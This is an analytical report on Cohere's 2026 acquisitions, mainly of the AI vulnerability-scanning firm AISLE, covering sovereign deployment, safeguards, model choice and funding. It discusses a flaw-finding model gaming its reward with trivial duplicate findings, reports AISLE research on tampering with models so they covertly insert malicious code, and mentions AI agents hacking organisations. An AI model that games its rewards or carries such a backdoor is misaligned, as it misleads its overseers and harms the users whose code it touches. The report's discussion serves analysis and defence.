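If every confirmed flaw earns the same score, the model does best by collecting easy but trivial ones. It might reach the same overflow through a hundred slightly different photos, or find crashes that require settings nobody uses. The checker can remove duplicates, but it also needs some measure of importance. Published severity scores are unreliable for this, because a reward based on them would teach the model to look for more flaws like the curl one that scored 9.8 although the maintainers rated it low.

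A photo that proves Photofold has a flaw is also a starting point for attacking it. A model that learns to produce such files for defenders can produce them for anyone with access to it. Training the model to repair flaws as well as find them would shift the balance slightly towards defence, but learning to repair a flaw also involves learning how it works.

Cohere's promise of privacy also limits the loop. When customers run its products on their own machines, Cohere has no access to their data, so it can't train on their findings unless they agree to share them. Without those findings, the training examples will have to come mostly from open-source software.

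### Published safeguards

In February 2025, more than a year and a half before Cohere Cyber existed, Cohere published the first version of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, which set out its approach to dangerous uses of its models (Cohere, 2025). The framework rated the possible harm from someone prompting a model to write malicious code as "high to very high", but rated the likelihood as low because companies normally control what their employees may do with internal tools.

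That reasoning is sensible for a model that summarises contracts in a bank, but less so for Cohere Cyber. Employees who use a security product may have to produce working proof that a flaw exists, so their company's rules would have to permit some of the behaviour that Cohere was counting on those rules to prevent. Cohere stressed in the document that risk depends on where a model is used, which is a good reason to assess the new division separately.

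The framework also divides responsibility for monitoring how people use the models. Where Cohere can see that use, it looks for malicious prompts and can cut off accounts. Customers who run the models privately are responsible for monitoring, and Cohere commits to making sure they understand this. Customers can also choose between settings that Cohere calls Safety Modes. The strict mode prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence, but these rules do not settle whether a model should write an exploit.

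Leaving such choices to customers fits Cohere's promise to keep AI under their control. Security teams may also need a model that can write exploits, because it is hard to test a defence against an attack they can't reproduce. But Cohere's main safeguard then becomes its choice of customers. Anthropic also chose who could use Mythos, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Cohere couldn't do either with a copy on an air-gapped machine.

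In its October announcement, Cohere gave no rules on who could buy a model trained to find vulnerabilities, or on how much of that ability would go into the general models it sells to everyone. The second omission may matter more, because Fort is joining the team that trains those general models.

### Demand for security products

Several incidents in 2026 made AI-assisted hacking a concern for Cohere's usual customers. McLauchlan attributed the new urgency to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic and Google later disclosed hacking incidents, and the Canadian government reported that an AI agent had tried to break into Library and Archives Canada.

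In January 2024, well before these incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging over the following two years. In its assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it expected AI to do this mainly by improving the methods attackers already used.

Cohere Cyber can cite the growing threat to customers, but the emphasis on existing methods is awkward for a team known for finding zero-days. Defending against familiar attacks mostly means installing updates promptly, protecting passwords and limiting who can reach important systems. A company that neglects these measures gains little from learning about a previously unknown flaw. AISLE's original idea of using AI to fix flaws faster may meet this need better than its zero-day discoveries.

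Brejlová reported in *Vlčkův startup Aisle jde do evropské kybernetické infrastruktury* that AISLE had also partnered with a European Union agency to help secure a system for reporting vulnerabilities. Such a system is an attractive target because it can hold details of unfixed flaws. The partnership is a sign of trust, but it does not show how much governments will pay for AISLE's products.

### Competing products

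Cohere Cyber will compete with companies that have far more money and their own leading models. Anthropic has Mythos and OSS Scanner, and OpenAI has Codex Security. AISLE found more vulnerabilities in curl than either company, but Anthropic found the year's most serious curl vulnerability soon after AISLE's August success, which suggests that a company can lose its lead in this field between two releases of the same program.

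Google competes in both finding flaws and detecting attacks. In October 2025, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities, and reported that it had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. Google has owned Mandiant, a company known for investigating break-ins, since 2022, so it has years of experience in the live detection that Cohere Cyber has only promised.

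Zhang's answer is that many defenders can't comfortably use such services. In a post that McLauchlan quoted, he wrote that they often have to choose between securing their systems and exposing their intellectual property and telemetry (records of their machines' activity) to a supplier. He accused some suppliers of only "performatively" promising not to keep data. The post gave no evidence for that accusation, but the basic difficulty is real, because a scanner has to read the code it checks and a company's unfixed flaws are among its most sensitive secrets.

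This gives Cohere Cyber a group of customers who may not be able to use the most capable product. But AISLE has relied partly on other companies' models, and for customers who refuse to send code to those companies, Cohere Cyber will need models it can install on their premises. It has not published how many vulnerabilities AISLE's system finds with Cohere's models.

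## Security as part of sovereign AI

Customers may want to run AISLE's system on their own premises because their source code is secret, they fear losing access to a model, or a regulator is scrutinizing their outside suppliers. Cohere groups these concerns under "sovereign AI", its term for customers' control of their data, infrastructure and operations. AISLE's *Introducing Sovereign AI Cybersecurity*, which opens a buyers' guide, adds that nobody else should be able to change the AI or cut it off.

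Neither definition is standard. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, a Fortune interview with Gomez, Nolan (2026) wrote that some people use the term for the ability to train new models from scratch, while others just mean keeping sensitive information inside a country's borders. A company can therefore claim sovereignty when it has only kept that information in the country, which is the easiest part.

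### Five kinds of control

Control over an AI security system can be separated into five kinds. Whoever controls the data can read the code a customer submits and the flaws found in it. Whoever holds a model's weights, its trained parameters, can keep running it. The owner of the machines can shut them down. Whoever manages operations installs updates, sets limits on use and deals with failures. A government with legal power over any of these parties can order them to hand over data or stop a service.

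It is easy to overlook that the laws governing data depend on which company holds it as well as where it is stored. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. Vlček points out in *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* that this applies even to a customer's own AWS account. An American court could therefore order an American cloud company to hand over a German hospital's records stored in Frankfurt.

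The table compares four ways of running an AI system.

| Control over | Provider's public service | Private cloud | On-premises | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The provider receives it and promises how to treat it | Stays in the customer's closed-off section of a commercial cloud | Stays on the customer's machines unless a connection lets it out | Leaves only if somebody carries it out |
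| Weights | The provider can change or withdraw the model | The customer runs its own copy | The customer runs its own copy | The customer runs its own copy and never has to contact the supplier |
| Machines | The provider or its cloud company | The cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Operations | The provider | The customer runs the AI, the cloud company runs the machines | The customer, perhaps with remote help | The customer alone |
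| Law | Any country with power over the provider | Any country with power over the cloud company | Mainly the customer's own country | Mainly the customer's own country |

Cohere sells its models in all four forms. It also offers Model Vault, which it advertises as "fully-isolated" but as simple as ordinary online software. The customer apparently gets a separate installation that Cohere runs, which puts Model Vault between a public service and a private cloud. North, the platform for AI agents, has supported on-premises and air-gapped use since its launch in August 2025, according to *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* (Çelebi, 2025).

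Cohere promises "zero access to the data you process" on its sales page, *Private deployments*, but says in its technical documentation that a private cloud gives "somewhat less rigorous protection" than the customer's own machines. More control also means more work for the customer's staff.

### Command A+

In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+, a model that reads text and images, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can run, change and redistribute the model, including for profit, and Cohere can't revoke the licence for people who follow its terms. A customer could keep using Command A+ even if Cohere went bankrupt or Canada banned AI exports. Cohere has not released North or AISLE's commercial scanner under those terms, so customers' rights to both depend on their contracts.

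Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for each piece of text. Cohere says it can run on two of Nvidia's H100 chips or one newer B200.

An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two have 160. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model would need 436 gigabytes. It fits into 160 only if each parameter takes up less than 5.9 bits, so the two-chip figure must refer to a compressed version, probably with four bits per parameter. That version would need 109 gigabytes and leave some room for the text the model is processing, though compression can make a model slightly less accurate.

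### Scanning secret code on an air-gapped network

Suppose a defence ministry has a secret program that sorts reconnaissance photographs. The program has three million lines of code, runs on an air-gapped network and includes a copy of Photofold, the fictional photo-shrinking program. The ministry wants AISLE's system to check all of the code.

Everything the scan needs must be on the network before the scan starts. The ministry needs a server with suitable chips, AISLE's scanning system and at least one model. It also needs the tools to build its own program, because fuzzing runs the code. According to AISLE's *Your Security Tooling Shouldn’t Force You to Give Up Sovereignty*, the air-gapped version of its system comes with models already loaded.

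If the ministry prefers a Cohere model, it follows the steps in Cohere's *Private Deployment* documentation. Cohere sends a licence key and a list of containers, packages that each hold a program and everything it needs to run. Staff use the key to download the containers on a separate machine with an internet connection. They copy them to a disk, check it for malicious software and carry it into the secure building. There they load the containers into an internal store and change the installation settings so that the servers get them from that store instead of the internet. Cohere says setting up a private installation typically takes less than a day, but the ministry's security checks could take much longer.

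The staff can also compare hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. If the hash of the file on the disk matches one that Cohere supplied separately, nobody altered the file on the way. A matching hash doesn't show that the model was safe when it left Cohere.

A model can run inside the building only if its weights are stored there, which rules out Claude and OpenAI's online-only models. The ministry could use Command A+ or North Mini Code, a 30-billion-parameter model that Cohere describes as its first for agentic coding. Cohere also publishes compressed versions of North Mini Code for smaller machines. Larger open-weight models need far more equipment. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights alone would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 H100s.

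The scan takes three hours at the minimum speed AISLE advertises for Snapshot. It finds the unchecked picture size in Photofold and a faulty permission check in the ministry's own code. The ministry's programmers have to write the fixes themselves unless the ministry also installs AISLE's full platform.

The permission fix can stay on the network, where a programmer reviews, tests and installs it. If the program also runs on aircraft, staff carry the new version to them on approved disks.

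The Photofold fix is more awkward, because public websites have the same flaw. Somebody has to write a report for Photofold's maintainers that includes the faulty lines and a harmless sample photo but doesn't reveal what the ministry uses the program for. A security officer must then approve the report before it leaves the network. The ministry could instead fix its own copy without reporting the flaw, but that would leave everyone else exposed.

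Updates, including new models, scanner improvements and lists of recently published vulnerabilities, also arrive on disks. If the ministry accepts deliveries every three months, its scanner will sometimes be three months out of date. In her podcast interview with Bressers, Baloo recalled that AISLE reworked its scanner the day after Stenberg's August post about curl and submitted its findings roughly a day later. An air-gapped customer would not have received that improvement until the next delivery.

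The ministry also gets less help from AISLE's staff. They can't access its network to see the findings, and the ministry can't email them a secret function that the scanner has misread. Unless Cohere sends employees with security clearance to work on site, the ministry's own staff have to sort real vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

### The case for combining security and sovereignty

Zhang complains that some suppliers' promises not to keep customers' data are only for show. This is hard to test because customers can't see what a supplier deletes. Customers who run the software on their own machines don't have to rely on such a promise.

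Vlček writes in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* that Anthropic required that prompts and outputs from its Fable 5 model be retained for safety monitoring, even when customers used it through AWS. Anthropic stated this requirement in its terms, so it doesn't support Zhang's accusation. But a customer with secret code has the same problem whether or not the supplier discloses that it keeps the data.

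AISLE adds that online security services are attractive targets because they hold many customers' code, and details of its unfixed flaws, in one place. That is true, but a large supplier may protect its machines better than a small bank can protect its own.

Vlček's main argument is that a company that relies on a model to find and repair its flaws becomes less secure if it loses access to that model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic couldn't easily separate them from its other users. Fort says that three weeks before the withdrawal, he had warned officials at NATO headquarters about dependence on a single American company.

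The incident shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. AISLE's *Your Security Program Shouldn’t Depend on Geopolitics You Can’t Control* notes that access returned after a few weeks. Few customers could have come to depend on models that were three days old. Vlček also relays Anthropic's statement that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar security work.

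Using a scanning system that can switch between suppliers, as Cloudflare does, may be a cheaper precaution than running a model on-premises. Switching helps if one supplier fails or receives an order to stop, but not if the American government restricts all the leading American models at once. A foreign customer's choice therefore depends largely on how likely it thinks such a restriction is.

Gomez told Nolan that renting AI instead of owning it "is a national security risk", and that democracies should control the data centres, chips and models behind their critical systems. He said Cohere has no remote access to its disconnected installations and cannot revoke the service.

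Sovereign AI arguably also needs security products. A customer that runs its own AI system takes on work that an online provider would otherwise do, including finding and fixing software flaws. If attackers break into the server, the customer loses control of its data even if it owns the machine. Customers' need to secure their private installations is probably the best reason for Cohere to sell AISLE's scanner alongside its models.

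Vlček also makes a financial case. AI security work involves reading large codebases and checking the results repeatedly, which becomes expensive when a supplier charges for every token. He argues that this tempts customers to skip the least promising code, which may contain serious flaws. A company with its own machines pays almost nothing extra for each further scan, but it has to buy the chips first, and they cost the same when idle. Owning the machines therefore suits a bank that scans its code every day better than one that wants an annual audit.

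Regulation is a weaker reason to keep a security scanner in-house than sales material sometimes implies. AISLE itself acknowledges that none of the rules it lists literally requires an on-premises or air-gapped system, and that regulated companies routinely use cloud services. Keeping the scanner in-house does make some of a regulator's questions easier to answer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, makes banks answerable for the risks their technology suppliers introduce.

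### American chips, investors and data centres

Cohere still depends heavily on the United States. The H100 and B200 are Nvidia chips. AMD (2025) announced that customers can also run North and the Command A models on its chips, but AMD is American too. Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, Cisco and Salesforce have invested in Cohere, directly or through their investment arms. Particle.news' *Bell and Cohere Launch Sovereign AI Platform on Canadian Data Centres* reported that Bell hosts Cohere's models in six Canadian data centres, but that Cohere's own computing capacity was to come from an Ontario site run by CoreWeave, an American company.

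Cohere itself may be subject to American law. When it released Command A+ in May, it said it was headquartered in both Toronto and San Francisco.

How much this matters depends on how the customer runs the software. An American court could order Cohere to hand over data, but Cohere has none from the ministry's air-gapped network. The ministry's chips would keep working if Washington banned further sales, and a minority shareholder in Cohere cannot switch them off. A Model Vault customer has less protection, because Cohere runs the service.

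Even the ministry still depends on America, though, because an export ban could stop it from replacing broken chips and stop Cohere from buying the chips to train its next model. A private installation protects what the customer already has, but under a ban the scanner would gradually fall behind attackers.

Gomez accepts part of this objection. He told Nolan that not every country will have every layer of AI technology at home, and that democracies should share capacity through alliances and back a few "champions". This is realistic given an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Nolan, that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power. But sovereignty then means choosing whom to depend on, and Gomez runs one of the companies that would benefit.

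### A Canadian supplier in Europe

Cohere is also a foreign provider to a buyer in Prague or Paris. Hemmadi reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* that the company formed with Aleph Alpha will have its headquarters in Canada and that Cohere will remain Canadian-owned. Gomez's warning against renting from abroad would therefore apply to a European government that used Cohere's public service.

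Cohere responds by working with European companies that supply the machines. Channel Post MEA's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions* describes a plan to offer Cohere's products on STACKIT, the cloud service of the German retailer Schwarz Group, which is also financing Cohere. In Spain, Cohere has a preliminary agreement to supply models while IndraMind, part of the defence group Indra, supplies the computing (Cohere, 2026). If a European company runs the machines and holds a copy of the weights, Canada could block updates but would find it hard to shut the system down.

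The sale leaves AISLE's European customers with less sovereignty. In June Fort presented AISLE as an alternative to Mythos "from Europe, with love". Four months later AISLE agreed to be bought by Cohere, which is based in Toronto. Canada is a close ally of the EU, so the practical risk may be small. But customers had no say in who bought AISLE, even if they ran its software on their own machines.

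### How strong are Cohere's models?

A customer who insists on control may have to accept a weaker model. Cohere gave no benchmark scores when it announced Command A+. It said it had built the model for real business tasks rather than standard tests. The company's examples included querying databases and analyzing financial documents, but not finding vulnerabilities.

*How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, a piece of AISLE sales material published after Kimi K3 came out in July, argues that open-weight models now rival the best closed ones. It says that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on coding tests, and that GLM-5.2, also Chinese, beat Claude Code at detecting vulnerabilities in a test by the security company Semgrep. AISLE didn't mention Command A+, although it had been available for about two months and a strong Canadian model would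 have suited an argument aimed at customers worried about sovereignty. AISLE may not have tested it.

AISLE usually replies that the scanning system matters more than the model. Fort accepts that Mythos is "almost certainly much more powerful" in general and claims to match it only at finding zero-days. Vlček cites AISLE's record in OpenSSL, curl and other projects to argue that privately run models can produce results. But AISLE hasn't said how many of its CVEs came from models a customer could install, so the record is weak evidence of what the ministry would get on its air-gapped network.

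A weaker model may still be a good purchase for the ministry, which can't use an online model and would otherwise rely on static analysis, fuzzing and its own staff. A bank that can use either the weaker model or an online one has a harder choice, because attackers will use the strongest model they can get.

### Tampered models

Cohere says Command A+ has "zero hidden backdoors" because customers have full visibility into the model. AISLE's research gives reason to doubt that argument. Baloo told Bressers that AISLE's researchers had shown how to tamper with a model so that it inserts malicious code into particular codebases while appearing to help. They tried this on models from Alibaba, OpenAI and IBM, and on Cohere's North Mini.

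The experiment doesn't suggest that Cohere's models contain backdoors, since AISLE's researchers made the changes themselves. An attacker would have to do the same and then get a customer to install the altered copy. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Checking hashes protects the ministry against changes made after the model left Cohere, but the ministry has to rely on Cohere's internal security, for which Baloo is now responsible, to prevent earlier changes.

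### Which models AISLE will use

AISLE has called its system "model-agnostic", meaning it can work with models from different companies. Baloo said it is "never overly reliant on any single LLM". She said AISLE tests each model on tasks such as detecting vulnerabilities, using a private collection of flaws it has found, and may then train the model further.

AISLE has named only some of the models its software has used. It has named Anthropic's models, and it says the software has also used GPT-OSS-120b, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3 with good results. But these three also appear in Fort's published experiments, so they may not be the models used to find AISLE's CVEs.

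Cloud customers can connect AISLE's system to models they already use through Microsoft, Google or Amazon. For on-premises customers, AISLE supplies what it calls its own "optimized" or "proprietary" models. Fort described the models behind AISLE's record as "widely available or open-source-derived", so the proprietary ones are probably other companies' open-weight models that AISLE has trained further. AISLE doesn't say whose models they are, and a ministry that refuses to use Chinese technology would need to know whether its scanner is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

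In October, Cohere said it would combine AISLE's vulnerability research with its own models, but did not say whether AISLE's system would still support other companies' models. Cohere has good reasons to favour its own. It earns money from them, it can train them on security problems, and it could tell the ministry where every part of the product came from. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be less willing to supply a division of a direct competitor.

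But using only Cohere's models could make the scanner worse. Fort's experiments showed that the best model changes from task to task, and AISLE has warned customers that relying on one model means inheriting its blind spots across their whole codebase, a warning that applies equally to Cohere's models. Cohere will most likely make its own models the default for private installations and keep the others available in the cloud, where customers can already use them.

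Cohere could show how much performance AISLE would lose from such a change by running Command A+ on AISLE's private collection of vulnerabilities and publishing the results next to those of the models AISLE uses now.

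## How the purchases fit Cohere's finances and expansion

By Cohere's count, AISLE and cubic were the last two of its four deals in 2026. In May it bought Reliant AI, which makes research software for drug companies. In September it signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that, like Cohere, sells AI to governments and regulated industries. Meanwhile, Cohere was raising what it called the largest private financing ever for a Canadian technology company.

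Cohere and the Canadian government usually give figures in Canadian dollars (C$), while much of the press uses US dollars (US$). Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converted C$1.6 billion to about US$1.14 billion, or about 71 US cents per Canadian dollar.

| Company | Location | Date in 2026 | What Cohere gained | Price | Status in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
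| Reliant AI | Montreal and Berlin | May | Research software for drug companies, biomedical data, researchers | Not in the announcement | Complete |
| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg and Berlin | Plan in April, signed 16 September | AI software, researchers, ties to German institutions | Unclear, perhaps US$2 billion in shares | Signed, probably not closed |
| AISLE | Prague and San Francisco | Letter of intent in October, completed in November | Vulnerability scanning and repair, security staff | Undisclosed, probably at least a billion Czech crowns | Complete |
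| cubic | London | November | Code review, a very small team | Undisclosed | Complete by Cohere's account |

### Reliant AI

Karl Moritz Hermann, Richard Schlegel and Marc Bellemare founded Reliant AI in 2023. Its main product, Reliant Tabular, pulls evidence from scientific papers and regulatory documents. A drug company could use it to gather every published trial of one type of drug and compare their doses and side effects.

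When it announced the purchase, Cohere said it would take over Reliant's customers, including the drug makers GSK and Kyowa Kirin, and use the technology in North for Pharma, a version of its agent platform. Hermann became vice-president of "AI verticalizations" in Berlin, a title that suggests the job is to adapt Cohere's products to particular industries. Bellemare became vice-president of modelling in Montreal. Cohere did not mention a job for Schlegel in the announcement.

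The AISLE deal came five months later. Both companies were young and specialised and served customers with confidential material, and Cohere gave founders from each company senior jobs that extended beyond their old products.

### Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha describe their deal as a merger, but a source told BetaKit in April that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha (Alex Riehl, BetaKit, September). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have joint headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will be a research centre. Aleph Alpha co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer will become chief operating officer, and co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer.

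When it signed the agreement, Cohere also promised investment in both countries and "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" (Cohere, 2026). That phrase could cover anything from a German board seat to a rule about where data may go.

The US$20 billion in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) is the reported value of the combined company, not the price of the deal. According to the AI search service Komo, Cohere's shareholders will hold about 90 per cent of the company, which would leave Aleph Alpha's owners with shares worth around US$2 billion. This is only a rough estimate because Komo is a weak source.

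The price would be high for Aleph Alpha's business alone. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) that the company had revenue of less than a million euros in 2023 and had since moved from training leading models to software that helps organisations use AI. But as part of the deal, Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns part of Aleph Alpha, pledged 500 million euros (about C$800 million) to the combined company and agreed to lead its next financing.

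It is unclear whether the Aleph Alpha deal has closed. On 13 November Cohere listed it among four transactions it had "completed" during the year, but on the same day Scott wrote that the deal was in its final stages. In September the companies had said that it still needed regulatory approvals and should close before the end of the year.

Scott's version is more likely to be right. Cohere's post linked Aleph Alpha's name to the announcement of the signed agreement, not to news of a closing. The staff numbers also fit, since Cohere expected the merger to take it past 1,000 employees, but Scott put its workforce at just over 800 in November. Cohere seems to have counted a signed agreement as a completed deal, so the same sentence is also slightly weaker evidence about the legal form of the cubic purchase.

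Merging companies normally have to operate separately until regulators approve, so until the deal closes, Cohere can plan around Aleph Alpha's researchers and government customers but can't direct them.

### The Series E round

Cohere can afford these purchases because of its Series E, its latest sale of new shares to private investors. On 29 October, Cohere (2026) announced the round's "initial close", meaning that a first group of investors had committed and others could still join. Cohere is seeking up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion).

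Reports of Cohere's value differ mainly in whether they include the new money it is raising. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) gives Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion and Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion, which excludes the new money. Adding US$5 billion to Bloomberg's figure gives US$25.5 billion, or almost exactly C$35.7 billion, so Cohere's figure assumes that it raises the full US$5 billion.

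In August 2025 Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital. A month later another US$100 million brought the valuation to about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Even without the new money, Cohere's value has roughly tripled in a year. Some of that increase may come from Aleph Alpha, since the Financial Times had already reported in April that the two companies together were valued at about US$20 billion.

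Investors seem to have wanted more shares than Cohere first planned to sell. In early September the Globe and Mail reported talks on a funding round of US$2 billion to US$3 billion at a valuation of about US$20 billion. By the end of October the target had grown to US$5 billion at almost the same valuation.

Cohere declined to say how much it has secured. Its chief financial officer, François Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", which should mean more than C$3.5 billion. The Canadian government's C$1.6 billion and Schwarz Group's C$800 million add up to C$2.4 billion, about a third of the target. Dina also names Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital, Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures as investors. Prosperity7 belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 noted in *拟融资334亿！* (2026).

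Several of these investors also do business with Cohere. Nvidia makes the chips Cohere's models run on, Bell is a customer and hosts the models, and Schwarz Group's cloud service is to supply computing. Such ties can help a young company, since an investor that is also a customer has an extra reason to want the product to work. They also make the investment weaker evidence of what an outsider would pay for a stake in Cohere, because part of the money may go back to the investors as payment for chips or data centres.

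A stock market listing would give Cohere another source of money and let early investors and employees sell their shares. Chadwick helped lead Uber's listing while he worked there. But Cohere has less need to list soon because several billion dollars of private money is on the way.

### The Canadian government's stake

The government will buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. If it invests the full amount at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, it will own about 4.5 per cent of the company. The government calls the purchase a commercial investment, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said all Canadians would share in the company's success.

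The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the conditions of the investment. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada, which seems compatible with a second headquarters in Berlin. It must also invest in research partnerships, create opportunities for students and recent graduates, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

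Cohere has apparently promised more than the government's list shows. MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) reports 500 more jobs than the list, along with a sum for research that the list does not include. The additional jobs may be non-technical, or the company may have set itself a higher goal than the government required.

The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on jobs and investment. This gives it some leverage, because it could presumably withhold later payments, but the listed conditions include no penalty for missing a target. The conditions also protect Cohere's location more than its ownership, since foreign investors could buy a growing share of the company while its headquarters stayed in Toronto.

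Public bodies had supported Cohere before. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada took part in the September 2025 extension. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, also mentions $240 million, presumably Canadian, from a federal programme for AI computing. The new stake is far larger than either and will make the government a shareholder in a company that also wants to sell to it.

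### Revenue

Cohere says its annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to the end of September 2026. ARR is what a company would earn in a year if its current subscriptions and contracts continued unchanged. ARR doesn't include costs, which are high for a company that trains its own models.

Cohere's actual ARR is less certain. Sacra's profile puts it at US$150 million at one point, while 中财网 reported in September 2026 that it had reached US$240 million that year. If ARR was about US$150 million in September 2025, growth of 165 per cent would have taken it to about US$400 million a year later. If it was US$240 million in September 2026, it had been about US$90 million the year before. Bloomberg's valuation is therefore roughly 50 to 85 times Cohere's yearly revenue, so investors are paying for future growth.

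Cohere also reports that its customers increased 20-fold in a year to 300. That implies it had only 15 a year earlier, although in August 2025 alone it had named eight large companies it was working with. The count probably covers organisations with substantial contracts and leaves out programmers who pay small amounts to use the models online.

Sacra estimates that about 85 per cent of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments. Customers who already run Cohere's models privately are natural buyers for AISLE's scanner, since they can install it alongside the models.

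### What AISLE and cubic may have cost

The best clue to AISLE's price is still the Czech interview that put it in the billions, most likely of crowns. A billion crowns is about C$70 million, or 1 per cent of the full Series E, and five billion would be 5 per cent. A billion US dollars would be a fifth of the round, which seems a lot for a company that had been public for a year.

The number of employees doesn't show whether AISLE's price was a billion crowns or a billion US dollars. For about 50 people, the first comes to around US$1 million each and the second to US$20 million. The higher price can't be ruled out on that basis, because Bloomberg's valuation of Cohere works out at about US$25 million per employee. At US$1 million to US$25 million per employee, cubic's team of three would be priced at US$3 million to US$75 million, a range too wide to be useful.

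Earlier funding is also a poor guide to the purchase prices. cubic seems to have raised only about half a million US dollars, but a buyer pays for what a company has become since then. Knowing that AISLE's early backers include Jeff Dean of Google doesn't indicate a price either, because individual investors may put in anything from a few thousand dollars to several million.

The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. Cohere could have paid partly in its own shares, which would save cash and let the acquired companies' founders profit if Cohere's value keeps rising. It could also have made part of the price depend on the founders staying for several years. Without knowing those terms, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the Series E Cohere spent on the two deals.

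AISLE's salaries would total US$10 million a year if each employee cost US$200,000, which is probably high for Prague. Cohere could pay that for decades out of the Series E, and computing is the larger expense in its plans.

### Mistral and the American companies

Cohere's closest rival in size and strategy is Mistral, a French company that also sells models that customers can run themselves. In September 2026 Mistral announced it was raising 3 billion euros at a valuation of 21 billion euros, including the new money. Riehl converts these to C$4.8 billion and C$33.7 billion. The two companies are therefore worth almost the same, and Cohere's round will be larger than Mistral's if it reaches its target.

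Mistral was valued at US$14 billion in September 2025, twice Cohere's valuation at the time (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). The chip-equipment maker ASML led the funding round at that valuation and agreed to use Mistral's AI in its products. Cohere has since caught up in valuation, helped by a merger and two governments' interest in an alternative to American AI.

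Cohere is small compared with its largest American competitors. Goldman wrote in April that it had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had spent billions on talent, chips and data centres. OpenAI announced a US$40 billion funding round in March 2025, eight times what Cohere was seeking a year and a half later. Google can pay for its AI work with profits from its other businesses.

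Cohere therefore can't expect to win by training the biggest model. It has to find work for which a smaller model and a good product are enough, or customers who can't use the American services. AISLE suits both aims if its scanning system can make up for a weaker model. Otherwise, Cohere will be competing in a field where the strongest model has a large advantage.

### Reasons to buy several small companies quickly

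The simplest reason for Cohere to buy rather than build was to save time. AISLE needed about a year of secret work and another year in public to build its scanner and earn the trust of curl's maintainers. Cohere could have hired security researchers and started from nothing, but by 2026 its customers were already worried about AI-assisted attacks, and the American companies already had products.

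Cohere can also sell AISLE's scanner to its existing customers, which include banks such as RBC and TD. AISLE would have found those customers harder to reach alone, because a startup of 50 people may spend many months persuading a bank to let its software access confidential code. If 30 of Cohere's 300 customers each paid US$500,000 a year, for example, the scanner would bring in US$15 million, which might cover the AISLE team's salaries.

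The deals have also brought in people who can work on Cohere's models, the area where it is weakest against its rivals. Bellemare now helps lead modelling, Fort is joining the group that trains the main models, and Weinbach is to run research once the merger closes. Researchers like these are expensive to recruit one at a time, and buying a company also brings in their colleagues.

Small purchases limit the damage from a bad one. If cubic's product fails, Cohere will probably lose a tiny fraction of the Series E and may still have several good engineers. Scott expects more European deals and thinks Cohere has the money for them.

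### Integration, retention and scattered products

Cheap purchases can still take up a lot of senior people's time. Cohere has to fit Reliant's software into North for Pharma, test AISLE's scanner with Cohere's models, and decide what to do with cubic. It must then combine its research with Aleph Alpha's. The engineers who know Cohere's models best will be in demand for all of this while they are also supposed to be training the next model.

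The combined company will also have many senior people with a say over its models. They include Weinbach, Bellemare and Fort, as well as Zhang, the chief technology officer, and Joelle Pineau, whom Cohere hired from Meta in 2025 as chief AI officer. Their titles overlap enough that disagreements seem likely, though their responsibilities may be clear inside the company.

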